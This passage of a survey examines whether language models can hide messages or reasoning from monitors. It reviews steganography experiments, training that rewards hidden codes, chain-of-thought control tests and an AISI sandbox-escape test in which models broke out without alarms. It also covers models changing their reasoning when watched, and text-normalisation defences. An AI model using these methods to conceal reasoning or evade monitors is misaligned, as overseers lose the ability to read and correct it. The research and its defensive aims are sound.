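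This check is limited because the model's training may never have included such an error. It shows whether the model follows the notes or the internal calculation when the two disagree, but the model might have used both when they agreed.

### What models can do from instructions alone

Zolkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, tested whether that year's leading models could hide messages and reasoning. Under ordinary conditions, the models could not hide even short messages without a monitor noticing. They could succeed when they had a private scratchpad and had agreed on a code beforehand.

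Zolkowski and colleagues' best result on steganographic reasoning was that models could track a two-state variable through a few updates. Schulz and colleagues repeated this work with seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and concluded that the small improvement in the original study was probably not steganographic reasoning.

In July 2026, they ran their own prompted tests on eight newer models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and three Qwen models. Each model received a description of the task, a code and two worked examples, and had to record ten values in the first sentence or two of an answer. In a variant, the models designed their own codes and wrote complete answers.

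Several combinations of model and code made messaging both accurate and covert, which is consistent with the earlier finding that an agreed code helps. For steganographic reasoning on the shell game, essentially no combination was both accurate and covert. Accuracy fell to chance after the first few values, while in messaging it stayed near 100% at every step. No model beat its own no-reasoning baseline by reasoning covertly. Even when the reasoning didn't have to be disguised, only GPT-5.5 beat its baseline by reasoning in code.

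GPT-5.5 could send messages from the description alone and reason in undisguised code after a few examples, but it showed no steganographic reasoning however many examples it saw.

A sender and receiver may have less need to agree on a code beforehand if they are copies of the same model. Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues (2026), in *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 to hide 50 short messages in pictures that it drew by writing code. They then showed each picture to the model in a new session and asked whether it contained a message, without explaining how the message might be hidden. The model had used the same type of code, based on the heights of objects, in 33 of the 50 pictures, and 23 of those 33 showed a night skyline. The researchers published one example of each of the five types of code they found, and the model had read four of the five correctly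 in a new session. The study tested images, but a tendency to choose similar codes could also help two copies of a model communicate through text.

### What training adds

Prompting can miss an ability that a little training would bring out. Schulz and colleagues therefore tried reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, to hide five states of the two-state task in answers to mathematics questions. The reward rose with the share of values that a program could decode and fell with the monitor's suspicion. (Whether ordinary training could produce a similar reward by accident is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

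The model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about a hundred training steps, with nearly perfect accuracy in both. On steganographic reasoning, its accuracy stopped improving at 69%, even after 760 steps. A model that got the first two values right and guessed the other three would average 70%. The step-by-step results fit this explanation, since the trained model encoded the first value correctly and was near chance from the third onward.

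Pressure to look innocent doesn't explain the failure, because the messaging test applied the same penalty. Nor does lack of room in the text, since five two-state values need only 5 bits, about 1% of the entropy Roger and Greenblatt measured in an average mathematics answer. The result was much the same when the model designed its own code.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries, and this model may never have tried the right behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem by training the model on examples in which a program has already applied the code correctly. Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned six models, with between 30 billion and 975 billion parameters, on two hidden tasks, the shell game and the three-valued running total from the background section. The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to reach 95% accuracy or, if it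 never did, the number of steps tried and the final accuracy.

| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: steganographic reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not in 1,400 (40%) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not in 10,000 (39%) | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
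| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not in 21,000 (52%) | 1,900 | not in 19,000 (50%) |
| Inkling | 1,000 | not in 2,000 (36%) | not tested | not tested |

In the six successful cases, steganographic reasoning took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging. Encoded reasoning took no more than 200 steps for any model. On the running total, where chance is 33%, gpt-oss-120B scored 39%, which shows almost no learning. On the shell game, where chance is 20%, Lightning-30B scored 50%, which shows some learning.

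Two of the five failures, Inkling's on the running total and Qwen's on the shell game, are weak evidence because the researchers stopped training after only twice as many steps as messaging had needed. Qwen learned the running total only after twenty times as many steps as messaging, so it might well have learned the shell game with more training. The other three failures came after about ten times as many steps as messaging.

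Another odd result is that gpt-oss-120B learned the shell game, in theory the harder task, but not the running total. The two tasks used different codes, one based on spacing and the other on formatting, so how easy a code is to use may matter as much as the difficulty of the calculation. An auditor who tests only one code could therefore miss an ability that another code would reveal.

The corrupted-value check suggests that the successful models had learned to use their notes. After a corrupted value, Qwen and Inkling-Small continued from the wrong value, while Nemotron-3-Super and gpt-oss-120B produced values that matched neither the true sequence nor the one that followed from the wrong value. No successful model returned to the true values after the first three or four positions, which is also about as far as the failing models got without usable notes. Schulz and colleagues regard this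 as good but not conclusive evidence of steganographic reasoning.

### A visible task that makes hiding easy

The results were very different when the visible task was a knapsack problem, where the goal is to find the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays under a limit. The researchers asked for a heuristic solution, in which the model lists many trial packings and reports the best. It doesn't much matter which packings the model tries, so it can use those choices to record hidden values without making the answer look strange.

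Using this visible task and eight worked examples, GPT-5.5 tracked the two-state variable through 24 steps and encoded every step correctly. Its final answer was right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without writing anything. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model apparently couldn't track 24 steps internally. The improvement of 46 percentage points is also more than three times the largest gain that Baherwani and colleagues found from filler, although their tasks were different. Together, these results are strong evidence that the model was using its hidden notes.

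GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to succeed from instructions and examples alone. The other eight were Claude Sonnet 5 and the seven models that had taken the earlier prompted tests alongside GPT-5.5. But training made the task easy even for the small Qwen model that had stopped at 69%. With nine hidden steps in a knapsack answer, its encoding accuracy rose from chance to 100% within about twenty training steps and stayed there.

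That training rewarded each hidden value separately, which is more feedback than models usually get. When the researchers rewarded only the final answer, the small model stayed at chance, but Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which is about eleven times larger, reached 100% by step 30. Its hidden intermediate values also became correct, although they weren't rewarded. The prompt had described the code, so the model didn't have to invent one, but the final reward alone was enough to teach it to keep hidden notes.

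Schulz and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how much a model must do in a single pass through its weights. Messaging involves no calculation and encoded reasoning involves no ordinary text, but steganographic reasoning in ordinary prose requires the model to read the last value, calculate the next one, encode it and continue the visible answer, all at once. *NEST* (2026), which prompted 28 models in its first version and 34 in a later one, similarly describes hidden reasoning as computing an intermediate result and, in the same pass, embedding it in a coherent answer to an unrelated question.

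In the knapsack answers, the model has almost no other work to do at the positions that carry hidden values, so the task becomes close to undisguised encoded reasoning. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, entropy is a poor guide to how easily a model can hide its reasoning, because two texts with room for the same number of bits may differ in whether the model can choose freely or has to search for a suitable word at every step.

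AI agents' work contains many such free choices. Schulz and colleagues give variable names in computer code as an example, and the order in which an agent tries equally promising options may be another. An auditor who tests a model only on essays or chat answers could conclude that it can't reason steganographically and then deploy it on work that makes such reasoning much easier.

### Whether models can control their chains of thought

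All these experiments hid information in the visible answer. Hiding it in the chain of thought also requires control over how that text is written, and until recently models had very little of it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) measured this control with more than 13,000 tasks. Each combined a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as writing it only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. The score was the share of chains of thought that followed the instruction.

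Across 13 models, scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models often noticed in their chains of thought that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Telling them someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores slightly. Larger models did somewhat better, while longer reasoning reduced control. Reinforcement learning on mathematics cut one 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's score by more than a factor of ten.

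At the time, OpenAI presented low control as reassuring but warned that it didn't know why control was low or whether it would stay low. Control rose about six months later. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which compared models on chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 followed the instructions in 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%.

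The UK's AI Security Institute also found an increase, using its own test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in the institute's samples, Astra obeyed the instruction 93% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%. These percentages aren't comparable with OpenAI's because the tests differ. The institute found that control still weakens considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

In November, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning can increase control, as can training on text written by other models. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model has little control just because it has had a lot of reinforcement learning. The March result for OLMo had suggested that more reinforcement learning would keep control low, but it came from only one small model trained on mathematics.

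A high score on these tests shows that a model can control its wording, but not that it can hide reasoning in it. Writing in lowercase means applying one fixed rule, while hiding notes requires a model to vary the text according to a calculation that it is still doing. A low score doesn't prove that the chain of thought is free of hidden information, because the tests measure only whether a model can change its wording on request, and training can tie wording to hidden facts without giving the model that ability.

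### Results for newer models and the problem of refusals

The newest OpenAI model in Schulz and colleagues' study was GPT-5.5. OpenAI ran a more realistic test on the next two, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. It gave each model a software-engineering job and told it to secretly solve a mathematics problem at the same time, hiding the numerical answer in the code it delivered. OpenAI chose problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so that the model couldn't do them without writing out its reasoning.

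GPT-5.6 Sol could usually solve some of the problems on their own, but it almost always failed them when it had to do the software work at the same time. This is consistent with the idea that doing both at once is the hard part. Astra solved those problems alongside the software work, but a monitor that read its chain of thought and actions detected the mathematics every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably cannot do complex harmful reasoning that requires a chain of thought without its monitors detecting it.

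The result is encouraging, but this test alone doesn't support so broad a conclusion. OpenAI had told the monitor to look for irrelevant mathematics, and a monitor in real use wouldn't be told what a hidden task involves. The problems also required long calculations, while some harmful plans might need only a few hidden steps. The visible task, software work, may offer plenty of free choices, but the model had only instructions to hide its work, without a convenient code or training in how to use one. In Schulz and colleagues' experiments, the code and the training took the models from failure to 100% accuracy.

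Schulz and colleagues' own results have a similar weakness. They used the strongest methods, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, only on small and medium-sized models, and tested the leading models only with prompts. In the prompted knapsack test, only GPT-5.5 succeeded. When training rewarded only the final answer, the larger of two Qwen models succeeded and the smaller failed. The failures of mid-2026 models are therefore a poor guide to what later models can do. Schulz and colleagues would like the leading AI companies to run this kind of training on their own models. Anyone who repeats the tests on a newer model has to measure that model's no-reasoning baseline and perhaps lengthen the hidden task, because models are getting better at working things out internally.

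Models may also refuse prompted tests. Claude models often refused to attempt steganographic messaging or reasoning, so Schulz and colleagues left them out of every prompted test except the knapsack one, which didn't trigger refusals. Refusing is good behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the model has the ability, and neither does a poor score if the model isn't trying.

In *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*, Shiromani and colleagues (December 2026) use transfer effects to look for evidence that a model can reason steganographically, so that developers can better judge how safe it is. Transfer effects are the changes that training on one task causes in a model's performance on another. Such a test could be especially useful for models that refuse direct requests. But it needs a comparison with models known to lack the ability at the start, because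 the test's own training could teach a model to reason this way.

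## Judging whether training would teach a model to hide information

In the experiments above, researchers deliberately rewarded a model for hiding information. Developers of commercial models don't want this, but some of their training may reward it anyway. Whether training teaches a model to hide information depends on what the reward favours and on whether the model ever happens to produce a code that training can strengthen.

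### The incentive argument

Roger and Greenblatt note that developers fine-tuning a model usually reward correct answers but may also penalise some of the steps that lead to them, because those steps make the text too long or users dislike reading them. If training leaves the wording free, the model can avoid the penalty and still benefit from the steps by encoding them in its choice of words.

A small calculation shows when training would reward a model for hiding its reasoning in a code. Suppose a task gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts p points for reasoning written in plain English. The model is right 98% of the time with written reasoning and 50% without it. With a code that works as well as plain English, it would also be right 98% of the time.

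| What the model does | Average reward | With p = 0.2 | With p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons in plain English | 0.98 − p | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Writes no reasoning | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reasons in a code the penalty misses | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The code scores higher than plain English at any penalty above zero. With no penalty, the two score the same, and if the model could get 98% without writing anything, it could drop its reasoning and do just as well. So training creates an incentive to use the code only if it penalizes plain reasoning and the model can't do the task without writing out its reasoning in some form.

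Training can penalize openly stated information for reasons unrelated to misconduct. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* that customers prefer tidy reasoning and that regulators may want harmful-sounding thoughts removed. Some developers already reward the quality of intermediate steps as well as the final answer.

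The argument is weakest in explaining how a model would discover a code. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model tries, and writing "R" for heads earns nothing unless the model also reads "R" as heads. Human writing contains almost no examples of such codes to imitate. Roger and Greenblatt reply that trained systems do learn things people never do, as the Go program AlphaGo did when it surpassed the players whose games it had learned from. But they add that models must be able to "explore their way into it". Most of the evidence is about whether models can do this.

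### A code that helped a model agree with its users

A 2023 experiment by Roger and Greenblatt shows that a code can help a model do its task. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer political questions in line with the user's unstated views. A typical biography gave the user's birth year and said that they had liked or disliked the president elected when they were a certain age. For example, a user born in 1950 who disliked the president elected when they were 22 disliked Richard Nixon, the Republican elected in 1972, and is therefore probably liberal. The model could work this out if it wrote out its reasoning, but not in a single forward pass.

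In the version with a code, each of the 18 possible election years had its own opening sentence. For 1972 it was "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand", which a reader would have seen only as a slightly too formal introduction. Models trained to use the code matched the user's views significantly more often than models trained to answer directly.

To test whether the gain came from the extra tokens rather than the code, the researchers also trained a model to begin with one of the 18 sentences at random. This model did no better than the one that answered directly.

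The researchers ran the training with the code six times, and in two runs the model never learned to use the code accurately. The gain is an average over all six runs, so it was probably larger in the other four.

The researchers invented the code and supplied 2,000 examples of it, so the experiment does not test whether a model would discover a code by itself. They chose this approach because they thought the models of the time were unlikely to be reasoning this way on their own, and that getting them to start would be too hard.

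### Penalising particular words

Skaf and colleagues did not suggest a code in any prompt, leaving the model to discover one itself. They used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on tasks that it could do much better with written reasoning. As in the calculation above, the reward was a point for the right answer minus a penalty. A simple program applied the penalty when it found forbidden strings in the chain of thought.

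When the researchers banned the asterisk on multiplication problems, the model switched to "times". When they banned that and several related strings, it switched to a typesetting command for a multiplication dot. They then banned about 70 synonyms suggested by another language model, and it switched to a different Unicode character that looks like an asterisk. This fits the discovery problem, since each substitute already meant "multiply" and the model had already learned to interpret it.

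The second task has no such synonyms. The model was told whether a coin started as heads or tails and whether each later flip landed on the same side as the one before, and it had to name the final side. When training penalised "Heads" and "Tails", the model began writing "R" and "L" instead. In other runs it used "S" and "D", or "P" and "D". These letters have no prior connection with coins, so the model had to learn during training both to write the code and to read it.

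To check whether the model needed the letters, the researchers wrote the beginning of its chain of thought themselves on 320 problems. When they wrote only the label "Flip 1:", accuracy stayed at 98%. When they added a fixed "R" or "L", regardless of the coin's true state, accuracy fell to 56% and 55% respectively. The inserted letter would be right about half the time, so a model that simply continued from it would score about 50%. Both results are about two standard errors above that, so the model may occasionally have recovered from a wrong letter, but it mostly continued from the letter it was given.

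This check matters because reasoning can disappear from view under a penalty for different reasons. The model may stop the behaviour, write nothing useful, or go on reasoning in its internal activations while its written words no longer matter. It may also put the information into a code, as it demonstrably did in the coin task. When OpenAI penalised "bad thoughts" and the misbehaviour continued, the experiment didn't establish which of these had happened.

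A third task used stories about named characters and penalised the model for using their names. The model learned to replace the names with its own codes, and it did the same with names that had never appeared in that training. A developer who penalises a list of words may therefore teach a model to replace other words with codes too. Skaf and colleagues worry that a model could pick up this habit under harmless pressure, such as a preference for friendly-sounding reasoning, and later use it to hide something dangerous. Their experiment shows only that the habit spread from some names to others.

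Later researchers dispute whether any of this is steganography. Skaf and colleagues call reasoning steganographic if a given monitor can't detect it and the model needs it to solve the task. The result meets that definition, but the monitor was only a string search. Under Schulz and colleagues' definitions, the coin model's reasoning was encoded rather than steganographic, because its text doesn't appear to be about anything else and a person would probably guess within a few lines what "R" and "L" stand for. The multiplication model's reasoning was barely encoded, since anyone can read "times".

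The distinction affects what the experiment predicts, because a string search leaves thousands of readable substitutes unpenalised and the model needs only a small change to reach one. A monitor that checks meaning would penalise "R" and "L" too, so the model would be much less likely to try a safe wording by chance. When Schulz and colleagues used such a monitor, their small Qwen model learned to pass messages but stalled at hidden reasoning in ordinary prose, even though the prompt described the code.

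### Messages between models

The incentive to use a code should be stronger for two models that have to share information than for one model reasoning alone. A model reasoning alone can always do more of its reasoning internally, but a model receiving information can't see the sender's activations, so everything must go through the text.

Mathew and colleagues reported in *Hidden in Plain Text* (2024) that hidden messaging can develop between models communicating under an overseer. A badly specified reward led their models to hide in their messages information that the overseer was meant to keep out. Skaf and colleagues say that groups of models developed such schemes spontaneously, but "spontaneously" overstates the result, because Mathew and colleagues designed their training methods to bring out steganography. The result is still better evidence than the 2023 experiment that models can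 discover such schemes, since nobody gave these models a finished code.

This evidence concerns only messaging. Every success so far with hidden reasoning has had some help from the experimental setup. Roger and Greenblatt supplied examples, Schulz and colleagues described the code in the prompt, and Skaf and colleagues used a monitor that was easy to evade. Even then, Skaf and colleagues report difficulties in getting to their "successful experiments" on the coin task. Nobody has shown a model inventing a code and then reasoning in it while a monitor checks the meaning of its text.

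This is mildly reassuring about the models tested, most of which were small. The most worrying result is that the larger of Schulz and colleagues' two Qwen models learned to keep hidden notes when only its final answer earned a reward. That model had been told the code, whereas a model without that help would have to invent one. Larger models trained for longer try more things, so they may be more likely to do so.

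### Odd language without concealment

Reasoning can also become hard to read when nothing in the training favours hiding information. The best-known case is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, published excerpts of its chain of thought that repeatedly use ordinary words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "vantage" and "illusions" in senses not found in dictionaries. Some passages are close to unintelligible.

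This looks like linguistic drift, which can occur without a penalty. If the reward depends only on the answer, nothing ties a word in the chain of thought to its usual meaning. A model can start using "disclaim" for some step of its own, or as a verbal tic, without losing reward, and training may strengthen the habit just because the word was there when the answer came out right.

Drift should build up gradually and affect reasoning about every subject, including subjects that no monitor checks for. If a model is learning concealment, the change should instead begin after someone introduces a penalty and cluster in the passages that the penalty would have caught. Text that conceals information well would also read normally, whereas o3's vocabulary is easy to notice.

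But the finished text may not be enough to tell them apart. A reader who saw "R" and "L" in the coin model's reasoning and didn't know how it had been trained would probably take them for harmless shorthand. To find the cause, a developer can repeat the training without the penalty and see whether the odd wording still appears.

Text that a monitor can't follow is a problem whether the wording has drifted or is hiding something. Drift might also make later concealment easier. A model that already uses forty words in private senses has part of a code, so if training later penalizes plain reasoning, the model has much less left to discover. This is speculation, but it is a reason to take strange vocabulary seriously.

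### What changed in late 2026

OpenAI in November and AISI in December reported that models are becoming harder to monitor. Many of their findings concern reasoning that models don't write out, and someone auditing wording has to separate those findings from the rest.

OpenAI studied two stand-ins for monitorability and calls both imperfect. One is how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought. This ability improves with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model after it has learned to predict large amounts of text and before any fine-tuning. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits per token, so a lower figure means better predictions. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles evidence from several sources that lower perplexity is strongly correlated with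 better problem-solving without a chain of thought. Developers aim for lower perplexity when training a base model, so they are unlikely to give it up.

GPT-6 Astra also succeeded at mathematics without written steps in AISI's measurements. None of this puts a code into the text, and if anything it weakens the incentive to invent one, because a model that can do a task without writing out the steps has less need for notes.

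Sources disagree about why Astra changed so much. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI attributes the drop to greater capability and rules out both direct pressure on the chain of thought and the architecture, including its "recurrent depth". draganover cites reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its activations through the same layers several times, and argues that such designs add to unwritten reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests another cause that OpenAI didn't consider: training text may now contain many descriptions of laboratories reading chains of thought. If OpenAI is right, even a developer who avoids penalising written reasoning will see it become less informative as models become more capable.

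The other stand-in, control over the chain of thought, does concern the written text, so OpenAI's finding that some kinds of training increase this control is relevant. AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, and recent models did this better than older ones, according to 凤凰网科技. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often models do it in ordinary use. Leaving something out is also easier than encoding it. A model that avoids mentioning a plan hides it from the monitor but keeps no notes that it could read later.

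Models have long had much more control over the wording of their answers than over that of their chains of thought. Lee, He and colleagues found in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about wording 61.9% of the time in its final output and 2.7% of the time in its reasoning. Almost every developer trains directly on final outputs, so an auditor looking for learned codes should probably search them at least as hard as the reasoning.

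AISI's most striking figure has no bearing on wording, because the monitor in its test checked only the models' actions and never read their reasoning. AISI had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to restrict what they can do. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without raising an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% leaves out refusals, which occurred in 64% of all episodes, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

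Models write differently when they think someone is reading. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, and OpenAI found that its agents write much less reasoning once they learn they are being monitored. For an auditor, a clean chain of thought from an announced test is therefore weaker evidence than one from ordinary use.

Taylor and colleagues conclude in AISI's technical report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily weaken them, however. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that training on problems with checkable answers can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor, even when nobody is aiming for that.

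Developers can also train a model to be easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a final training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. The reward is based on mutual information, the quantity I(M;T) from the discussion of capacity, and uses no monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to avoid one. In principle, though, a private code can be just as informative about the output as plain English. Their monitors got better at predicting unsafe responses, which suggests that the information was readable in these cases. A developer who uses the method on a model that may already have a code should check separately that its reasoning is readable.

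### Warning signs in a training setup

Somebody with access to the training can look for the conditions under which a code would pay and the model could find one.

- Any reward or penalty that depends on the chain of thought. It may be there by mistake, as OpenAI discovered when it found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning. OpenAI investigated and thought substantial effects unlikely. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence largely but not wholly reassuring: it removed about 80% of the extra concern that the reviewer would otherwise have felt. The practical check is to look at exactly what text each grader received.
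- A narrow penalty, such as a word list or a single fixed monitor, because many readable substitutes lie just outside it. Length penalties deserve a look as well, since they make plain English expensive whatever it is about.
- A large gap between the model's accuracy with and without written reasoning. Where there is no gap, the model gains little from hidden notes.
- Visible work with many interchangeable choices, such as variable names or the order of trial solutions, especially if only the final result earns a reward.
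- Several models that share a reward while an overseer limits what they may tell each other.
- Training text written by other models, which can increase control over the chain of thought and may bring their habits of wording with it.

Outsiders can rarely inspect any of this, but they can ask for the developer's own measurements. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper, asked developers to evaluate how monitorable their models are and report the results. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that under the EU's code of practice, developers file this report with the AI Office.

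The training record can also show the problem as it develops. In the coin experiment, the penalties declined while the model kept getting the right answers. If it had lost its notes without replacing them, its accuracy would have dropped towards 50%. A developer who sees a monitor's alarms decline should plot them against success at the task, and against the rate of misbehaviour if that can be measured without reading the reasoning. If the misbehaviour continues after the alarms stop, the model has either moved the reasoning into its activations or found another way to write it. Inserting a false value into the notes, as Skaf and colleagues did, can help distinguish the two if the developer has some idea where the notes are.

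## Normalising characters, tokens, formatting and order

An auditor who can't inspect a model's training can still change its text before anyone reads it. The easiest way is canonicalisation, rewriting text by fixed rules so that equivalent forms become identical. If a sender encodes a bit by choosing between "shut" and "close", a rule that turns every "shut" into "close" erases that bit. The auditor doesn't need to know the code, or even suspect that there is one. Merging N equivalent forms removes up to log₂ N bits.

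Most such rules need no language model and take so little computation that an operator can apply them to every text. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, show how much treating every text matters. They hid messages in synonyms and had a second model rewrite the texts. Rewriting all of them stopped 103 of 104 messages, but rewriting only those that a cautious detector flagged stopped one.

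### From network traffic to text

Fisk and colleagues (2002) applied this idea to network traffic in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*. They studied how a firewall could act as an active warden by rewriting traffic as it passes. They concentrated on network protocols because a protocol defines objectively what each part of a packet means, whereas nobody can define exactly which details of a photograph matter. For example, packet headers contain reserved bits that receivers ignore, so a warden can set them to zero without affecting the connection.

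Minimal requisite fidelity is a measure of how far a warden should go in altering a message. Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team developed such wardens, describes it as a level of detail that end users accept but that destroys hidden channels. For text, that level depends on what the reader needs. Bold type can be removed from a message about a shop's closing time, whereas a Python program needs its indentation to run.

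### Characters and tokens

Two texts can look identical on screen and still consist of different characters. A Cyrillic "о" looks like a Latin "o", and Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters that don't show at all. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a filter that deletes invisible characters from AI agents' outgoing messages and replaces lookalikes with a standard letter. To test it, Metere wrote programs that hid random bits in messages and tried to recover them after filtering. For both kinds of character, the programs recovered the bits no better than chance.

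Metere measures what gets through as the mutual information between a hidden bit X and the recovered bit Y:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

In a finite sample this tends to come out slightly above zero even when nothing gets through, so Metere subtracts the expected excess, which for single bits is about 1/(2N ln 2) after N trials. A result of zero shows only that the receiver in the test recovered nothing, and Metere designed both the attacks and the defence. For invisible characters and lookalikes, a test is hardly needed, because no receiver can tell the variants apart if the filter maps them all to the same output.

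Metere treats this filtering as lossless, arguing that invisible characters have no legitimate use in agents' text. That is nearly true of English, but Persian spelling and many emoji use zero-width characters, and replacing every Cyrillic "о" would damage Russian. An operator therefore needs different rules for different scripts. Standard Unicode normalisation isn't enough by itself, because it merges the two ways of storing "é" (as one character, or as a letter plus an accent) but doesn't merge Cyrillic and Latin letters that look alike.

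The same characters can come from different tokens. By default, a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) always splits a given string the same way, called its canonical tokenization. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) calls any other token sequence that spells the same string non-canonical. Models sometimes write these sequences, such as "hel" and "lo" for "hello" in the earlier example.

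A model that receives tokens directly can distinguish different tokenisations of the same text, which look identical to a person. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that two versions of Llama 3.1 scored above 90% at repeating words from non-canonical tokens, but did no better than chance at telling such words from misspelt ones.

The remedy is to convert the tokens to text and tokenize the text again. This takes almost no computation, and systems that exchange ordinary text already do it. Agents that pass each other raw tokens do not, and neither does a model reading its own earlier tokens while it is still writing.

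Ordinary text loses very little when its tokens are normalised. Jiang (2026), in *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography*, found at most 8 non-canonical tokens per 1,000 in English, Chinese and Japanese. At that rate, the positions of these tokens can carry no more than about 0.07 bits per token, and normalising them doesn't change the choice of words. Such tokens are rare but can still disrupt a sender who relies on exact decoding. Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, found inconsistent tokens in 34 to 66% of 400-token texts, depending on the model, and lost roughly 5 to 10% of their 128-bit messages. But they and others have built schemes that avoid the problem, so an auditor can't rely on token inconsistencies to disrupt hidden messages.

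### Spacing, capitals and spelling

Extra spaces, line breaks, bold type and capital letters are visible but rarely change the meaning. An operator can collapse runs of spaces, convert markup to plain text and standardise capitalisation. These steps would remove five of the six codes that Schulz and colleagues designed for arbitrary text, leaving only the one that adds interjections.

Normalising spacing and case does more damage than removing invisible characters. Spaces determine the structure of Python code and plain-text tables, and lowercasing turns "US" into "us". For this reason, Metere's filter at first only records suspicious spacing and punctuation. In tests, all the hidden bits got through in this mode, and none did under full enforcement. A reasonable compromise is to normalise the prose and run code through a code formatter, which standardises the layout without changing what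 the program does. Any hidden information in variable names and comments remains.

Spelling offers fewer choices, such as "colour" or "color", "organise" or "organize", and "don't" or "do not". A style guide that permits only one form of each removes these choices, but it needs exceptions for quotations and names. For example, an "-ise" rule would misspell "World Health Organization".

Metere takes the same approach to wording, with a program that replaces synonyms with one standard word and puts active and passive sentences into the same form. In 40 trials of each code, recovery of the hidden information again fell to chance. But such a program can standardise only the pairs on its list, and words that are equivalent in one sentence may not be in another. For example, replacing "shut" with "close" works in "shut the shop" but changes the meaning of "shut up".

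### Order and numbers

Suppose Alice sends Bob a shopping list of ten items. Any of the ten can come first, any of the remaining nine second, and so on, which gives 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. The order can therefore carry

log₂(10!) ≈ 21.8 bits,

enough to encode any number up to two million, while the list still contains exactly what Alice needs to buy. Once Willie sorts the list alphabetically, only one order is possible. Since log₂ 1 = 0, all 21.8 bits disappear.

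Sorting is safe when the order of items has no meaning, as with the named fields in a data file, which Metere's filter also sorts. It would ruin a recipe or a ranking. Sorting also doesn't remove information hidden in the choice of items. If Alice could have picked any ten of twenty equally suitable items, she had 184,756 possible selections, so her choice can carry 17.5 bits even after Willie sorts the items.

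A number's notation and its last digits can both carry hidden information. 0.5, 0.50 and 5e-1 are the same number, so requiring one notation usually loses nothing. Unnecessary digits can carry more, about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) each. If a report needs only whole percentages, the four decimal places in "47.3182%" have room for 13 bits, and rounding to 47% removes them. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) includes numerical precision among the details that agents' messages should standardise.

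Rounding limits this channel but does not close it if the sender can also change the number itself. Metere found the same problem with the average brightness of images. After the filter rounded brightness to eight levels, each image could still carry up to 3 bits, and a simple one-bit code still worked.

### Fixed fields instead of free text

The most drastic rule replaces free text with a form. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for AI agents, requires outputs in highly sensitive settings to follow a template or use listed values. An auditor can calculate in advance how much information a form can carry. Three fields with four, three and two permitted values allow 24 combinations, so each form carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. However, the reader loses any explanation or unforeseen fact that doesn't fit a field.

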